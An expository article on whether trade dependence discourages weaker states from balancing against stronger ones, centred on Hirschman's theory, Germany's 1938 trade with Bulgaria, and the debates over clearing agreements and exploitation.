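# How trade dependence can keep weaker states from opposing a stronger one

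## What balancing is and how trade could discourage it

In international relations, balancing means acting against a stronger or threatening power by arming or by allying with others. Scholars have long argued about why some states that feel threatened don't do this, and one suggested reason is trade. If a powerful neighbour buys most of a country's exports, the government may decide that it can't risk losing that trade by opposing the neighbour. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the classic version of this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany as his main example.

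In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports. Bulgaria was legally free to join a coalition against Germany. It was a sovereign state, and in July of that year its neighbours had agreed to lift the limits that the peace treaty of 1919 had put on its army. But a government that joined would have had to expect Germany to stop buying, and Bulgaria's tobacco growers had no other customer of that size. Bulgaria also wanted back land it had lost in earlier wars, and Germany had a large and fast-growing army. Either of those might have kept Bulgaria out of such a coalition even if it had sold Germany nothing.

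### Balancing, bandwagoning, hedging and alignment

Internal balancing is balancing by arming, as Britain did before 1914 when it built battleships to stay ahead of the new German fleet. External balancing is balancing by alliance, as when France and Russia allied against Germany in 1894. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato 2015) examines two centuries of great-power behaviour and finds that these states consistently armed and copied their rivals' military advances but typically avoided alliances. A small state has less choice. Bulgaria had about six million people, while Germany had more than seventy million after it annexed Austria in March 1938. No arms programme could have closed that gap, so to balance, Bulgaria would have needed allies, and rearmament would mostly have helped it hold out until they arrived.

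Bandwagoning is joining the stronger or threatening power instead of opposing it. Italy did so in June 1940 by declaring war on France and Britain when France was close to defeat. The political scientist Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), treated bandwagoning as giving in to a threat and concluded that it was much rarer than balancing. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, thought this definition too narrow. He argued that states balance to keep what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, and can do so without being threatened.

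This matters for trade because a government can both fear losing a profitable market and hope to enlarge it. Two states may side with their best customer and sign the same treaty, one as a bargain for more sales and the other under pressure because it fears losing the sales it has. Bulgaria's trade with Germany ran through clearing agreements, under which two countries settle their trade through accounts at their central banks instead of in convertible currency. Asenova (2012) traces Bulgaria's preference for such arrangements partly to the benefits its political and economic elites expected from them. So at least some Bulgarians wanted this trade for their own reasons.

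Hedging is keeping ties with two rival powers so as not to depend wholly on either. Malaysia is the usual example. In *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, Kuik (2026) describes its decades of neutrality as a search for insurance, in which it avoids taking sides, spreads its partnerships and keeps fallback measures ready. Scholars disagree on what the word means. Some use it for a position between balancing and bandwagoning, and others for a policy of engaging a power economically while taking security precautions in case things go wrong (Haacke and Ciorciari 2022).

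The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, holds that hedging is the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers. If so, most small states are not balancing in the full sense at any given moment, regardless of who buys their exports. Finding a trade-dependent state that is not balancing is therefore weak evidence that trade is the reason. Researchers also have to ask what the state would have done without the trade.

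Alignment, the broadest of these terms, refers to which power a state sides with in its foreign policy. Egypt changed its alignment from the Soviet Union to the United States in the 1970s.

### What a weak state needs in order to balance

A weak state needs money and weapons to balance against a stronger one. Trade with the stronger state can help, since export earnings pay for arms, but it also makes the weaker state's government reluctant to offend its customer.

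Balancing also requires partners who are willing to fight and close enough to help. Walt expected weak states and states without available allies to be the most likely to give in. Such a state may avoid opposing a stronger one because it has no allies, rather than because it depends on trade.

Finally, it needs a government that is free to accept retaliation. Balancing burdens some people at home from the first day, while the danger it guards against may never arrive. In his later book *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller uses "underbalancing" for states that fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react to it, or react feebly. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book lists the four domestic conditions that he thinks determine whether a state underbalances: whether the elite agrees that there is a threat, whether the leadership is united, whether society holds together, and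 whether the government is secure in office.

Trade could affect each of these. Exporters who profit from trade with a neighbour have a reason to doubt that the neighbour is dangerous, and an insecure government has a reason to listen to them. Papayoanou argues in *Power Ties* that economic ties create strong domestic interests, which limit a leader's ability to raise support and resources against a threatening power. The result is weaker alliance commitments and lower defence spending. His theory concerns great powers. By extrapolation, the effect would presumably be stronger in a small country with one dominant customer and few other industries.

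### The claim as a chain of four steps

The claim that trade keeps weaker states from balancing combines several smaller claims:

1. Trade with the stronger power makes the weaker state dependent on it.
2. Because of this dependence, a stoppage would be costly for the weaker state.
3. Fear of that cost changes the weaker state's policy.
4. The changed policy includes not balancing.

Hirschman used the term "influence effect" for the power a state gains when its partners fear losing its trade. Each of the four steps can fail while the others hold, and a case that supports one step may provide little evidence for the next.

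Large trade flows do not always create dependence. China became Japan's largest export market in 2009, which some commentators treated as very important. Ross (2019), in *On the fungibility of economic power*, calculated that in 2014 exports to China, including Hong Kong, were about 3.6 per cent of Japan's gross domestic product (GDP), and exports to the United States about 2.9 per cent. The first figure is small, and the second is so close to it that Japan would have risked nearly as much by offending Washington as by offending Beijing. Ross therefore looks at both how much of a country's whole economy depends on sales to one market and how far that market is ahead of the next one. The share of exports alone, the figure people usually quote about Bulgaria, does not measure either of these.

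A dependent state by definition loses something when trade stops, but the loss may be reduced if other buyers appear or an ally lends money or opens its own market. Ross is unconvinced by the common objection that a stronger state will not carry out a threat that also hurts itself. The stronger state often does not need to carry out the threat, because smaller states tend to give way before they test it. Governments also accept far heavier losses when they go to war, so they may accept the lighter losses of a trade stoppage. The effect of a threat depends on the asymmetry, meaning how much more one side would lose than the other, and on how much each side cares about the dispute.

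A government that fears a stoppage may comply, but it may also try to reduce its dependence. The economist Barry Eichengreen gives the example of Italy, which in 2023 left China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. He attributes the decision to unease about financial dependence on China. That case was more about finance than trade, but the same reasoning applies to both. He thinks that, under Hirschman's own framework, we should expect states facing economic pressure to try to make themselves less vulnerable to it.

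Even a government that changes its policy out of fear may leave its defence policy alone, or use it to oppose the stronger state more. Brookings' *Sifting through Interdependence* describes Southeast Asian countries that deepened their strategic ties to the United States to offset their economic reliance on China. In these cases the first three steps seem to hold, but the last seems to produce more balancing instead of less.

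It also matters whether the stronger power wants to prevent something or undo it. Ross borrows from the study of military threats the idea that deterring a state from doing something it has not yet done is easier than compelling it to change what it is already doing. Keeping an unallied Bulgaria out of a coalition would have taken less leverage than pulling an existing member out of one. Ross reads Hirschman and his successors as claiming that trade can force a small state to change sides. The weaker claim, that trade can keep an unallied state from joining a coalition, is easier to believe, and evidence against the stronger claim does not refute it.

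### Three grades of political effect

Economic pressure can have very different results, which people who write about it often group together as "influence." It helps to separate these results by how much they weaken the targeted state's ability to defend itself.

The mildest result is a concession on a minor matter. Eichengreen notes that the Trump administration has used tariffs and export controls to press other countries to invest in the United States or to give American firms better market access. A government that accepts such terms gives up something of value, but it can still arm and choose its allies. However, a trade deal can also begin to restrict alignment. According to Kuik, provisions in the trade agreement Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 may allow Washington to prevent Malaysia from forging close ties with China.

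Silence on a dispute is more serious. In 2014 the leaders of Norway's government declined to meet the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, when he visited Oslo. China had frozen relations with Norway after the Nobel committee there gave its peace prize to a Chinese dissident in 2010, and Norway wanted them restored. This was a real change of behaviour under pressure, but Norway remained in NATO throughout. Votes at the United Nations are about as serious. Ross cites a 1976 study by Richardson which found that countries dependent on the American economy voted with the United States more often than others did. But a government gives up little by voting with a stronger state in the General Assembly, and it can do so while buying weapons to use against that state.

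The most serious result is that a state abandons an alliance or its own rearmament, and only this counts as a failure to balance. A state can retreat from one form of balancing while pursuing the other, as Belgium did in 1936. It ended its military agreement with France and returned to neutrality, which was a retreat from external balancing, but it also lengthened military service, which was internal balancing. Trade was not the main reason for either decision.

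A state can also fail to balance by never forming an alliance, which is much harder to observe than abandoning one. Bulgaria, for example, had no alliance against Germany to abandon in 1938. To show that trade was the cause, one would need evidence beyond trade figures, such as cabinet minutes or broken-off negotiations, that the government seriously considered such an alliance and drew back because of its exports.

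### Other reasons a state might not balance

Even when a state clearly fails to balance, trade may not be the reason. The most obvious alternative is fear of invasion. In Walt's theory, as Schweller summarises it, states respond to threat, which depends on a power's total strength, its nearness, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. Walt expects most states to balance against such a threat, but he allows that weak ones may give in. A weak state next to a strong and aggressive one is therefore likely to submit however much they trade.

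Germany in the 1930s is especially hard to judge for this reason. By most of the estimates Ross collects, German military spending rose by more than 700 per cent between 1933 and 1935, and production of military aircraft went from nothing to 840 in 1934 and 1,823 in 1935. Ross adds that rearmament was the main cause of German economic growth, and that this growth made Germany a large market for southeastern Europe's raw materials. Because rearmament expanded both the military and the market, comparing dates cannot separate their effects.

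Schweller stresses territorial ambition as the reason states align with a rising power. A state that wants land may join a rising power because that power can deliver it. In that case, trade accompanies the alignment but does not cause it. Bulgaria's claims to its neighbours' land make this a serious possibility.

Ideology may also draw governments together. In 1939, Franco's Spain joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, an agreement against international communism whose members included Germany and Italy, which had helped him win a civil war. Walt, who studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, found that ideology mattered less than people supposed. He also tested whether states pick allies in return for economic or military aid, an idea similar to the trade claim, and found little support for it. That result somewhat weakens the trade claim. But evidence about aid is a poor guide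 to the effects of trade, because a rival power can replace a grant more easily than it can replace the customer for a whole country's harvest.

A ruler may care most about staying in power at home. Schweller reviews several writers who argue that fragile governments side with a hostile power because it can help them against domestic enemies. He is not persuaded that this overturns Walt's theory, since such governments usually run weak states, which Walt already expects to give in. Domestic survival could still be an alternative explanation to trade dependence, because a government may value its customer's money or police advice against the opposition more than it fears a halt in trade.

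Ross argues that isolating the effect of trade requires cases in which the dominant trading partner is not also the dominant military power, and he has found none in European history. In the East Asian cases he examined, small states realigned only where the dominant trading partner was also militarily superior. His rule helps avoid attributing the effects of military power to trade. It does not show that trade has no effect where the two occur together, because a government that already fears invasion may still need another reason to give in.

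## Hirschman's theory of trade as a source of power

Hirschman wanted to explain how trade could give a government a reason to yield to a stronger state, even one it did not expect to invade. American Affairs' *Revisiting Albert O. Hirschman on Trade and Development* (2022) recounts that he fled Nazi Germany because of his Jewish ancestry, fought in the Spanish Civil War and helped refugees get out of Vichy France. Most economists ignored his book in 1945, and scholars of international politics took it up only in the 1970s. Alacevich (2024), in *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression*, sees the book as a product of the war and an influence on Hirschman's later work on economic development.

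Hirschman sets out the theory in the book's second chapter, using the ordinary trade economics of the time. In his account, both sides gain from trade, and he does not assume that strong countries cheat weak ones. The gain is the source of power, because a country that gained nothing from trade would lose nothing if it stopped and could not be threatened with a stoppage.

### The supply effect and the influence effect

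Hirschman used the term "supply effect" for the way imports add to a state's military strength. A country that sells machinery and buys oil, rubber and copper with the proceeds can equip a larger army than it could from its own mines and farms. But the benefit may vanish in wartime, when an enemy can stop the ships. Hirschman thought it absurd to argue, as some British free traders had, that open trade protects a country from famine even in war. They assumed either open seas or a very strong British navy.

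Hirschman regarded the power to interrupt trade as the root of the influence effect, which doesn't require military force. Any sovereign government can forbid its people to trade with another country, and a partner that would suffer from such a ban has a reason to stay on good terms, even if the government never uses or mentions this power. Since the partner can interrupt the trade too, a government's influence depends on how much more the partner would suffer than the government's own country would.

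The supply effect of trade depends on what a state buys for itself, while the state's influence over its partner depends on how much the trade is worth to that partner. A government that wants influence may therefore benefit from paying its partner generously, but one that only wants cheap raw materials has no reason to do so.

### When a partner cannot do without the trade

To measure what a country stands to lose, Hirschman used its gain from trade, an idea he took from the economist Alfred Marshall. The gain is the difference between what a country's imports are worth to it and what it could have made for itself with the resources it put into exports. Suppose a country uses land and labour worth 100 to grow tobacco and exchanges the tobacco for machines. If building those machines at home would have taken land and labour worth 160, the gain is 60. A country can trade a great deal and gain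 little if it could have made most of its imports at home with nearly the same resources. It gains most from goods that it can't make and can't easily replace.

The figure of 60 describes the loss after the country has adjusted. The loss would be greater in the first years, since tobacco growers can't quickly switch to building machines. Crescenzi (2003), in *Economic Exit, Interdependence, and Conflict*, connects what Hirschman called the "mobility of resources" with asset specificity, or how far land, equipment and skills lose value when put to another use. Adjustment is especially hard for a country whose exports differ from what its own people consume. If foreigners stop buying a country's wheat, its people can eat more of it, but Bulgarians could not have used their whole tobacco crop themselves.

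These losses also fall on particular people. Exporters who depend on one foreign customer, such as the sugar planters of nineteenth-century Hawaii, are a vested interest of the kind Papayoanou describes. Their pressure can make a trade stoppage much more damaging politically than the loss to the whole economy would suggest. A government whose supporters grow tobacco may not survive a loss that barely reduces national income.

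### When a partner cannot take its trade elsewhere

A country that badly needs to export may still be safe from pressure if it has other customers. Hirschman thought the main obstacle to switching was one partner's large share of a country's total trade. A seller that loses a customer that buys 5 per cent of its exports can probably place the goods with its existing buyers at a small discount, but one that loses a customer for half of them has to find new markets, possibly in a bad year. Hirschman did not recommend that states seek influence this way, but he reasoned that one that did should therefore trade with small countries, because it can take a large share of their trade without giving them a large share of its own.

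A strong state can also make its partner more dependent through the choice of goods they trade. It can encourage the partner to grow a crop that few others want to buy. It can also sell the partner machinery that needs spare parts from the same manufacturer, so that changing suppliers means replacing the machines.

Another method is for the stronger state to pay more than the world price for the weaker state's exports. If the world price of tobacco is 100 and the stronger state pays 130, growers earn 30 less on every unit they sell to anyone else. The higher price also leads farmers to plant poorer land, which is profitable at 130 but would lose money at 100. After a few seasons, much of the country's tobacco is too expensive for the world market.

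The method of payment can have the same effect. Under a clearing agreement, a country's export earnings go into an account that it can use only to buy its partner's goods, so selling to the partner commits it to buying there too.

### German and Bulgarian trade in 1938

Hirschman illustrated the argument with figures for 1938. Germany supplied 52 per cent of Bulgaria's imports and took 59 per cent of its exports. Bulgaria supplied 1.5 per cent of Germany's imports and took 1.1 per cent of its exports.

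To replace the German market, Bulgaria would have had to persuade its other customers to buy almost two and a half times as much. Germany could have replaced Bulgarian goods by buying about 1.5 per cent more from everyone else. To replace goods from Germany, Bulgaria would have needed its other suppliers to roughly double their deliveries, while Germany would have had to find other buyers for about 1 per cent of its exports. Although the goods and money involved were the same for both countries, a stoppage would have been a national emergency for Bulgaria, while a few German officials could have dealt with it.

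Germany took 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only 1.5 per cent of Germany's imports. The contrast is partly due to size. Both percentages measure the same trade, so Germany's total imports must have been about 39 times Bulgaria's total exports. This comparison makes any small country look dependent on a big one, even if they hardly trade. The 59 per cent is better evidence of dependence, because Bulgaria could in principle have sold more of its exports to other large countries.

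Neither kind of share measures the loss that Hirschman's theory is about. As with Ross's figures for Japan, one would also have to know how large the exports were relative to the whole economy. The shares don't show how much of the gain from trade each country kept, how long Bulgarian farmers would have needed to switch crops, or whether Germany could easily have found the same goods elsewhere. Germany probably could have, since Greek and Turkish farmers also grew the aromatic tobacco that German cigarette makers used. But a supplier of 1.5 per cent of a country's imports can have real leverage if those imports are a metal with no substitute. Trade statistics also don't record a government's willingness to put up with a loss.

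### Policies for gaining power and a rule for resisting it

Hirschman drew up a table of policies for a state that wants to gain power through trade. To secure the supply effect, the state should concentrate its imports on what its armed forces need, build up stocks, buy from neighbours and from friendly or subject countries, and control the sea routes. To gain influence, it should add to the methods already described by favouring poor partners, because a given gain matters more to them, exporting goods in which it has a monopoly, and handling its partners' trade with third countries.

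Some of these aims conflict, since money spent on overpriced tobacco cannot be spent on copper. But small, poor neighbours suit both purposes, because they have few other customers and their goods arrive overland, out of reach of an enemy fleet. Southeastern Europe fitted this description well.

Hirschman warned against reading the table as the German government's plan. In a passage quoted in *Economic Interdependence, Bargaining Power, and Political Influence* (Wagner, 1988), he wrote that Germany had turned towards the region before Hitler came to power, and for economic reasons. Both Germany and the countries there were in debt and had weak currencies. American Affairs contrasts this view with that of economists such as Alexander Gerschenkron, who blamed a specifically German tradition of aggression. Hirschman thought that any state could do what Germany did in the right circumstances,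 and that ordinary trade between large and small countries already provided the means. If he was right, a small state can't protect itself by checking whether its partner has bad intentions, because the partner can gain leverage before forming any.

Hirschman's defensive rule for small states is therefore that they should not let any one great power have too large a share of their trade, and should tie their economies to those of large countries no more closely than their prosperity requires. In Chapter VI of *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, he used an index to measure how well countries followed this rule. He squared each partner's percentage share, added up the squares and took the square root. A country that sells a tenth of its exports to each of ten markets scores about 32, and one that sells everything to a single buyer scores 100. Bulgaria, which sent 59 per cent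 of its exports to Germany, would score at least 59 however it divided the rest. Competition authorities now use a version of the index to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

The rule that a weaker state should spread its trade among several countries is hard to follow. After independence, Ireland still did most of its trade with Britain. It deliberately bought from a wider range of countries, but the share of its exports that went to Britain fell only slightly. A government can steer its country's purchases with tariffs and licences, but to redirect exports it must find buyers in other countries.

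Diversifying also costs money immediately, through worse prices and lost sales. *International Power* (2025), a working paper, turns Hirschman's idea into a bargaining model. In the model, a government that expects a rival to exploit its dependence later still has an incentive to reduce that dependence beforehand, through tariffs or support for domestic industry. The incentive is strongest where the trade is most lopsided and the goods are hardest to replace. This makes Hirschman's rule more specific, because a country could keep buying easily replaced goods such as shoes from a dangerous neighbour and buy its fuel elsewhere.

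Hirschman did not expect small states to solve the problem by themselves. He thought influence came from the sovereign right to interrupt trade, so the thorough remedy was to take that right away from states. He proposed giving an international body authority over trade policy.

### Wagner's objection

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued that unequal dependence does not by itself let the less dependent state obtain political concessions. He accepted that a state which needs a deal less can get a better deal, but he asked why it would take the benefit as political obedience.

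Suppose trade between a strong and a weak state creates a gain of 100. The two governments bargain over prices, and because the weak state needs the trade more, it gets 30 and the strong state gets 70. The strong state then demands that the weak state stay out of a hostile coalition. On Hirschman's reasoning, the weak state should give in as long as it would lose less by obeying than the 30 it would lose if trade stopped.

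Suppose that staying out costs the weak state 20 and is worth 10 to the strong one. If the weak state stays out and prices don't change, it is left with 10 and the strong state has 80. If it instead offered to sell its goods for 15 less, it would have 15 and the strong state would have 85, so both would prefer the discount to the political concession. But if the strong state could have extracted another 15, it would have done so when they first bargained over prices. The weak state already pays for its dependence through the terms of trade. The strong state has used its threat to stop trading to get those terms, and can't use it again to get something else.

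Now suppose that staying out of the coalition is worth 40 to the strong state and the weak state still loses 20 by doing so. The strong state can offer prices that are better by 25, which leaves the weak state with 35 and itself with 85. Both are better off than before, so they agree. The strong state gets its way, but it pays for the concession through the better prices. The same bargain would be available if the strong state were the more dependent of the two. A deal depends on whether the side that wants the concession gains more from it than the other side loses by giving it. Wagner concluded that this has nothing to do with how asymmetrical the trade is, or in which direction.

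Wagner's argument depends on the two governments having already bargained as hard as they could over the economic terms, and often they haven't. In most market economies private firms agree on prices, and a government can't simply order its importers to pay less for tobacco. The weak country then keeps a gain that the strong country's government can't easily take for itself but could still destroy with an embargo. Wagner's own reasoning allows for this. He noted that a large state that sets its tariffs to gain as much as possible from its partners would lose any chance of using the trade for political influence, which implies that a state that sets them less aggressively can still use it that way.

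Hirschman said that a strong state could also buy influence with subsidies, but he denied that subsidies were necessary. Some readers thought he meant only influence bought in this way, because Germany paid eastern European exporters more than the world price. Wagner disagreed, adding that if governments only bought and sold influence, it would be hard to see why they should give up control of their trade policy to prevent it.

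Governments may also value trade differently from the market. A premium on tobacco that costs the strong state 10 could be worth 30 to a government that needs the growers' votes, so the strong state could buy political concessions cheaply. Hirschman's argument about vested interests fits into Wagner's framework here, although Wagner largely left domestic politics aside.

The objection is right that nobody can infer from trade shares of 59 per cent and 1.5 per cent that Bulgaria would do what Germany wanted. It is less damaging to the claim that trade can discourage balancing, because states differ greatly in how much they give up by promising to stay out of a coalition. A state that doesn't feel very threatened gives up little and may make the promise in return for a better tobacco price. For a state that expects to be conquered without allies, hardly any trade concession would be enough.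 If Wagner is right, trade should be best at keeping states out of coalitions that they had no strong wish to join.

His argument also suggests that, in the historical cases, a strong state that is buying political concessions should be giving its partner better terms than the partner could get elsewhere. Poor terms would suggest that the strong state is using its advantage to make money instead.

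### Threats of stoppage when war is possible

In Wagner's analysis, two states bargain over trade without any prospect of fighting. Crescenzi adds the possibility of war. In his model, a challenger makes a demand and threatens to end trade. The target can comply or refuse, and if it refuses, the challenger either backs down or stops the trade. If the trade stops, the target has a last chance to give in before the dispute becomes a military conflict.

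The target complies at the start if losing the trade would cost it more than a certain threshold. Let V be the value to the target of what the challenger demands, p the probability that the challenger would win a conflict, and c the cost of the conflict to the target. The threshold is then

(1 − p)V − c.

With V at 100, c at 20 and an even chance of winning, the threshold is 30, so a target gives in if it would lose more than 30 from a stoppage. If the challenger's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, the threshold falls to 10. At 90 per cent it is minus 10, and the target gives in even if it sells the challenger nothing. A Bulgarian government that was sure of losing a war with Germany would be in this position. A challenger with a stronger army can therefore get its way with less trade dependence, and a strong enough one needs none. The formula illustrates the difficulty that Ross found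 in the historical record, where the dominant customer was usually also the dominant military power.

Crescenzi also concludes, as Ross does, that a threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the challenger badly. But if stopping trade would hurt the challenger more than giving up the demand and suffering the embarrassment of backing down, it would not carry out the threat. In this model the target knows that, so the threat would not work.

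Crescenzi's and Wagner's results differ largely because the target in Crescenzi's game can only accept or refuse, while the target in Wagner's can offer cheaper goods instead. Joining an alliance is close to a yes-or-no decision, so Crescenzi's version fits it better. But a frightened government could still offer economic favours in the hope that its neighbour will leave its alliances alone.

### Hirschman's criticism of his own theory

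More than thirty years after the book appeared, Hirschman criticised it himself in *Beyond Asymmetry*, a 1978 article that became the preface to the 1980 edition. One of his objections was that a country's dependence does not show how much hardship it will accept. Trade figures can help estimate the loss from a stoppage, but they don't show whether people would rather bear it than obey.

Cuba, for example, sent well over half its exports to the United States in the late 1950s, a share similar to what Bulgaria sent to Germany. Washington cut its purchases of Cuban sugar in 1960 and later banned nearly all trade, but Fidel Castro's government did not give way. It was determined to resist, and it could also sell much of the sugar to the Soviet Union instead. The change was still costly, and nobody could have predicted from the 1958 trade figures that the government would accept that cost.

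This criticism seems correct, but accepting it makes the theory harder to test. If a dependent state defies its customer, a defender of the theory can always say the state was unusually willing to suffer. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need evidence of that willingness from before the dispute, such as sacrifices the state had already made for the same cause.

Hirschman's other doubt about his theory concerned what he called the "disparity of attention". Because the dependent country relies so heavily on its main customer, it pays close attention to the relationship and can work single-mindedly at loosening the tie. The dominant country has many partners and bigger worries, so it may not notice or may not bother to respond. Wagner observed that both doubts concern matters outside the bargaining itself. Wagner's own objection would therefore stand even if Hirschman's doubts were mistaken.

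American Affairs uses the disparity of attention to explain American economic decline during the Cold War, arguing that the United States became absorbed in conflicts such as the one in Southeast Asia while western Europe and Japan turned into industrial competitors. But the same essay reports that Washington had willingly let countries discriminate against American goods to help them recover. Policy therefore explains at least part of what happened, which weakens the example. The essay's other example, the United States and China in this century, has the further problem that China soon became far too large a trading partner for Washington to overlook.

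The idea works better for small countries and slow changes. An official in a dependent state can spend years finding new buyers for a crop without anyone in the dominant country's foreign ministry noticing. But a great power is likely to notice when a dependent state joins a hostile alliance. The disparity of attention may therefore help a weak state reduce its dependence over time but give it little protection when it openly balances against the stronger state.

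## Germany's clearing trade with southeastern Europe: who exploited whom

By Wagner's reasoning, the prices Germany paid in southeastern Europe should help to show whether it was buying political influence or only cheap goods. Economists at the time disagreed about how good those prices were, and historians still do. The prices are hard to judge partly because Germany's partners could spend their clearing earnings only in Germany, so they could receive a seemingly generous price and still get very little for it.

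### Why convertible currency ran short

Convertible currency is money that its holder can freely exchange for gold or other currencies. In the 1920s Germany got much of its convertible currency by borrowing abroad, above all from the United States, but American lending largely stopped in 1929. In May 1931 Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, failed, and investors rushed to take their money out of central Europe. *Currency and Coercion* (Kirshner 1995) lists eleven countries that suspended convertibility within four months, including Germany, Hungary, Greece, Yugoslavia and Bulgaria. Importers in these countries then needed the state's permission to buy foreign money.

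The German state had little gold or foreign currency to sell. The reserves of its central bank, the Reichsbank, fell from 2,685 million Reichsmarks at the end of 1930 to 84 million at the end of 1934 (Ritschl 1991, *Die deutsche Zahlungsbilanz 1936-1941 und das Problem des Devisenmangels vor Kriegsbeginn*).

Clearing allowed countries to trade without paying each other in foreign currency. It began in August 1931, when Hungary ordered its importers to pay for foreign goods by depositing Hungarian money in blocked accounts. Switzerland responded by opening a matching account. Swiss importers of Hungarian goods paid francs into it, and Swiss exporters to Hungary were paid from it. By 1937, according to Kirshner, 38 countries had made 151 such agreements.

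Hjalmar Schacht, who ran both the Reichsbank and the economics ministry, introduced the New Plan in September 1934. It required German importers to get a permit before ordering foreign goods. Previously, they could order first and find out afterwards whether they would get the currency to pay. The permit offices favoured food and raw materials over finished goods, and favoured sellers in countries that would take German goods in return. Germany also sent its foreign creditors only part of the interest it owed, mostly through clearing accounts. In the same year Schacht created a clearing office in Berlin, which gradually became the centre for all countries trading with Germany, as GloCoBank's *Multilateral Clearing from Theory to Practice* describes.

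Southeastern Europe suited this plan because its countries badly needed buyers for their grain and tobacco after farm prices collapsed. They also wanted machinery, and they were as short of convertible currency as Germany was.

### One shipment through a clearing account

The first German-Bulgarian clearing agreement, in the spring of 1932, was a way to collect debts. According to Asenova's *German-Bulgarian Relations in the Inter-war Period* (2007), the German cigarette company Reemtsma bought tobacco for 50 million leva, and three quarters of that sum paid off debts that Bulgarians already owed German exporters. The two central banks made a general agreement in September.

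Suppose a cigarette maker in Hamburg buys tobacco for 100,000 Reichsmarks from a merchant in Plovdiv, at a fixed rate of 33 leva to the mark, which is close to the real one. The cigarette maker pays the marks into the Bulgarian National Bank's account in Berlin. The German authorities control this account, and the bank can't withdraw the marks or change them into pounds. The German authorities notify the bank of the deposit, and it pays the merchant 3.3 million leva from a matching account in Sofia, into which Bulgarians pay when they buy German goods.

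If a German cigarette maker buys tobacco from a Bulgarian merchant, and a factory in Sofia buys German lathes for the same amount, 3.3 million leva, the two purchases cancel out. The cigarette maker's marks go to the lathe maker, and the factory's leva go to the tobacco merchant. Both clearing accounts return to zero without any money crossing the border.

Now suppose the factory buys lathes worth only 60,000 marks. The account in Sofia receives 1.98 million leva, 1.32 million too little to pay the merchant. Bulgaria's other 40,000 marks stay in Berlin as a claim to German goods that haven't been delivered yet, although Germany already has the tobacco.

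The Bulgarian National Bank could make merchants who exported to Germany wait for their money until other Bulgarians bought German goods and paid for them. It would then pay the exporters in the order of their claims. This is hard on exporters and leaves the economy short of cash, but it tends to correct the imbalance because merchants who expect a long wait will sell less to Germany or ask German buyers for a higher price.

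The bank could instead issue 1.32 million new leva and pay the merchant at once. He then has no reason to sell less to Germany, and the imbalance can keep growing. The bank holds the 40,000 marks in Berlin as backing for the new money, so it has in effect lent them to Germany.

Bulgaria chose to pay its exporters in new money, and did so until the clearing system ended. Asenova contrasts this with Romania and Yugoslavia, which let the blocked marks lose value, so their exporters earned less in their own currencies. By the end of 1938, currency from clearing and similar deals made up about 14 per cent of the Bulgarian National Bank's assets. Such holdings can lead to what Kirshner calls "entrapment". A government that holds a lot of another country's currency wants it to keep its value, and so acquires an interest in that country's fortunes and changes its preferences without having been threatened.

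### What counts as exploitation

Writers who thought Germany exploited its partners meant different things by exploitation. The economist Frank Child, in a 1958 study of German exchange control, meant monopoly power, since Germany bought and sold so much that it could get better prices than competition would have allowed. Paul Einzig, a financial journalist who attacked the trade while it was going on, thought Germany took useful goods and sent back things its partners hardly wanted, such as toys. Historians often group Hirschman with these writers, although he was concerned with Germany's power rather than unfair prices.

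Einzig's charge does not fit Bulgaria well. The Bulgarian economic historian Liuben Berov, whose work Asenova summarises, found that metals and metal products made up about a third of Bulgaria's imports from Germany, and that machines and vehicles were equally important. Toys, jewellery and perfume made up a smaller share than before 1912. But Bulgaria, a country of farmers, got too little farm machinery and almost no fertiliser.

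Berov's price figures support Child better. Germany paid 35 to 50 per cent more than the world price for Bulgarian wheat, but it took only 8 to 14 per cent of the country's wheat exports. For tobacco, Bulgaria's main export, it paid much less than other foreign buyers did. Berov concluded that Germany offered high prices as propaganda on goods it bought in small amounts, and recovered the money on goods it bought in bulk. If he was right, Germany did not overpay for Bulgarian tobacco, unlike in the example used to illustrate Hirschman's argument in the previous section.

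However, the Bulgarian economist A. Christoforov found in 1939 that his country's export prices had been rising steadily while its import prices had hardly changed. Christoforov wrote when Bulgaria was close to Germany, and Berov published in communist Bulgaria in 1979, so neither could write freely about the Nazi economy.

All such prices are hard to interpret because the official exchange rate valued the mark well above its open-market value. If Germany paid Bulgaria 140 marks for wheat worth the equivalent of 100 elsewhere, but German machines also cost 40 per cent more than similar machines from other countries, Bulgaria gained nothing from the higher price.

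The economic historian Alan Milward argued in a 1981 essay that the small states had got good prices and a secure market during a depression, and that if there was any exploitation, they were exploiting Germany. He and Child disagree largely because they compare the trade with different alternatives. Bulgaria would presumably have done better by selling to any buyer for convertible currency, but by 1932 that was no longer possible. Marko Riascoff, who ran a bank in Sofia and later the Bulgarian National Bank, recalled in his memoirs that the French bought little and the British even less, while German firms sent people all over Bulgaria to make contracts. His bank handled much of the trade with Germany, so he had reason to defend it, but there is little doubt that Bulgaria lacked other large customers.

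The economic historian Larry Neal thought in 1979 that price comparisons could not settle the question, because blocked marks were not proper money. Germany's import prices had risen faster than its export prices, but he saw this as a sign of Germany's rapid economic growth, about 11 per cent a year from 1934 to 1938. He was more interested in how clearing affected Germany's partners. When a partner's central bank paid exporters in new money, it stimulated a depressed economy. The stimulus was larger if the country exported more or the bank bought the blocked marks at a higher rate. Neal judged that Bulgaria and Hungary had benefited most.

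Neal credited the policy with helping Bulgaria recover, but in Kirshner's account Germany entrapped Bulgaria through the same policy. Both could be right, because an economy that recovers by lending to its main customer has more to lose if that customer stops buying or never pays.

### Germany's secret balances for 1938–40

After 1935 Germany stopped publishing its balance of payments, the record of all its payments to and from other countries, but its statisticians kept compiling it in secret. The economics ministry's files contain foreign exchange balances with 35 countries for 1938–40. These record payments, while the published trade statistics recorded only goods. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used balances from these years to test the claim that Nazi trade policy had exploited smaller countries before the war, and found that trade policy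 alone had only a small effect.

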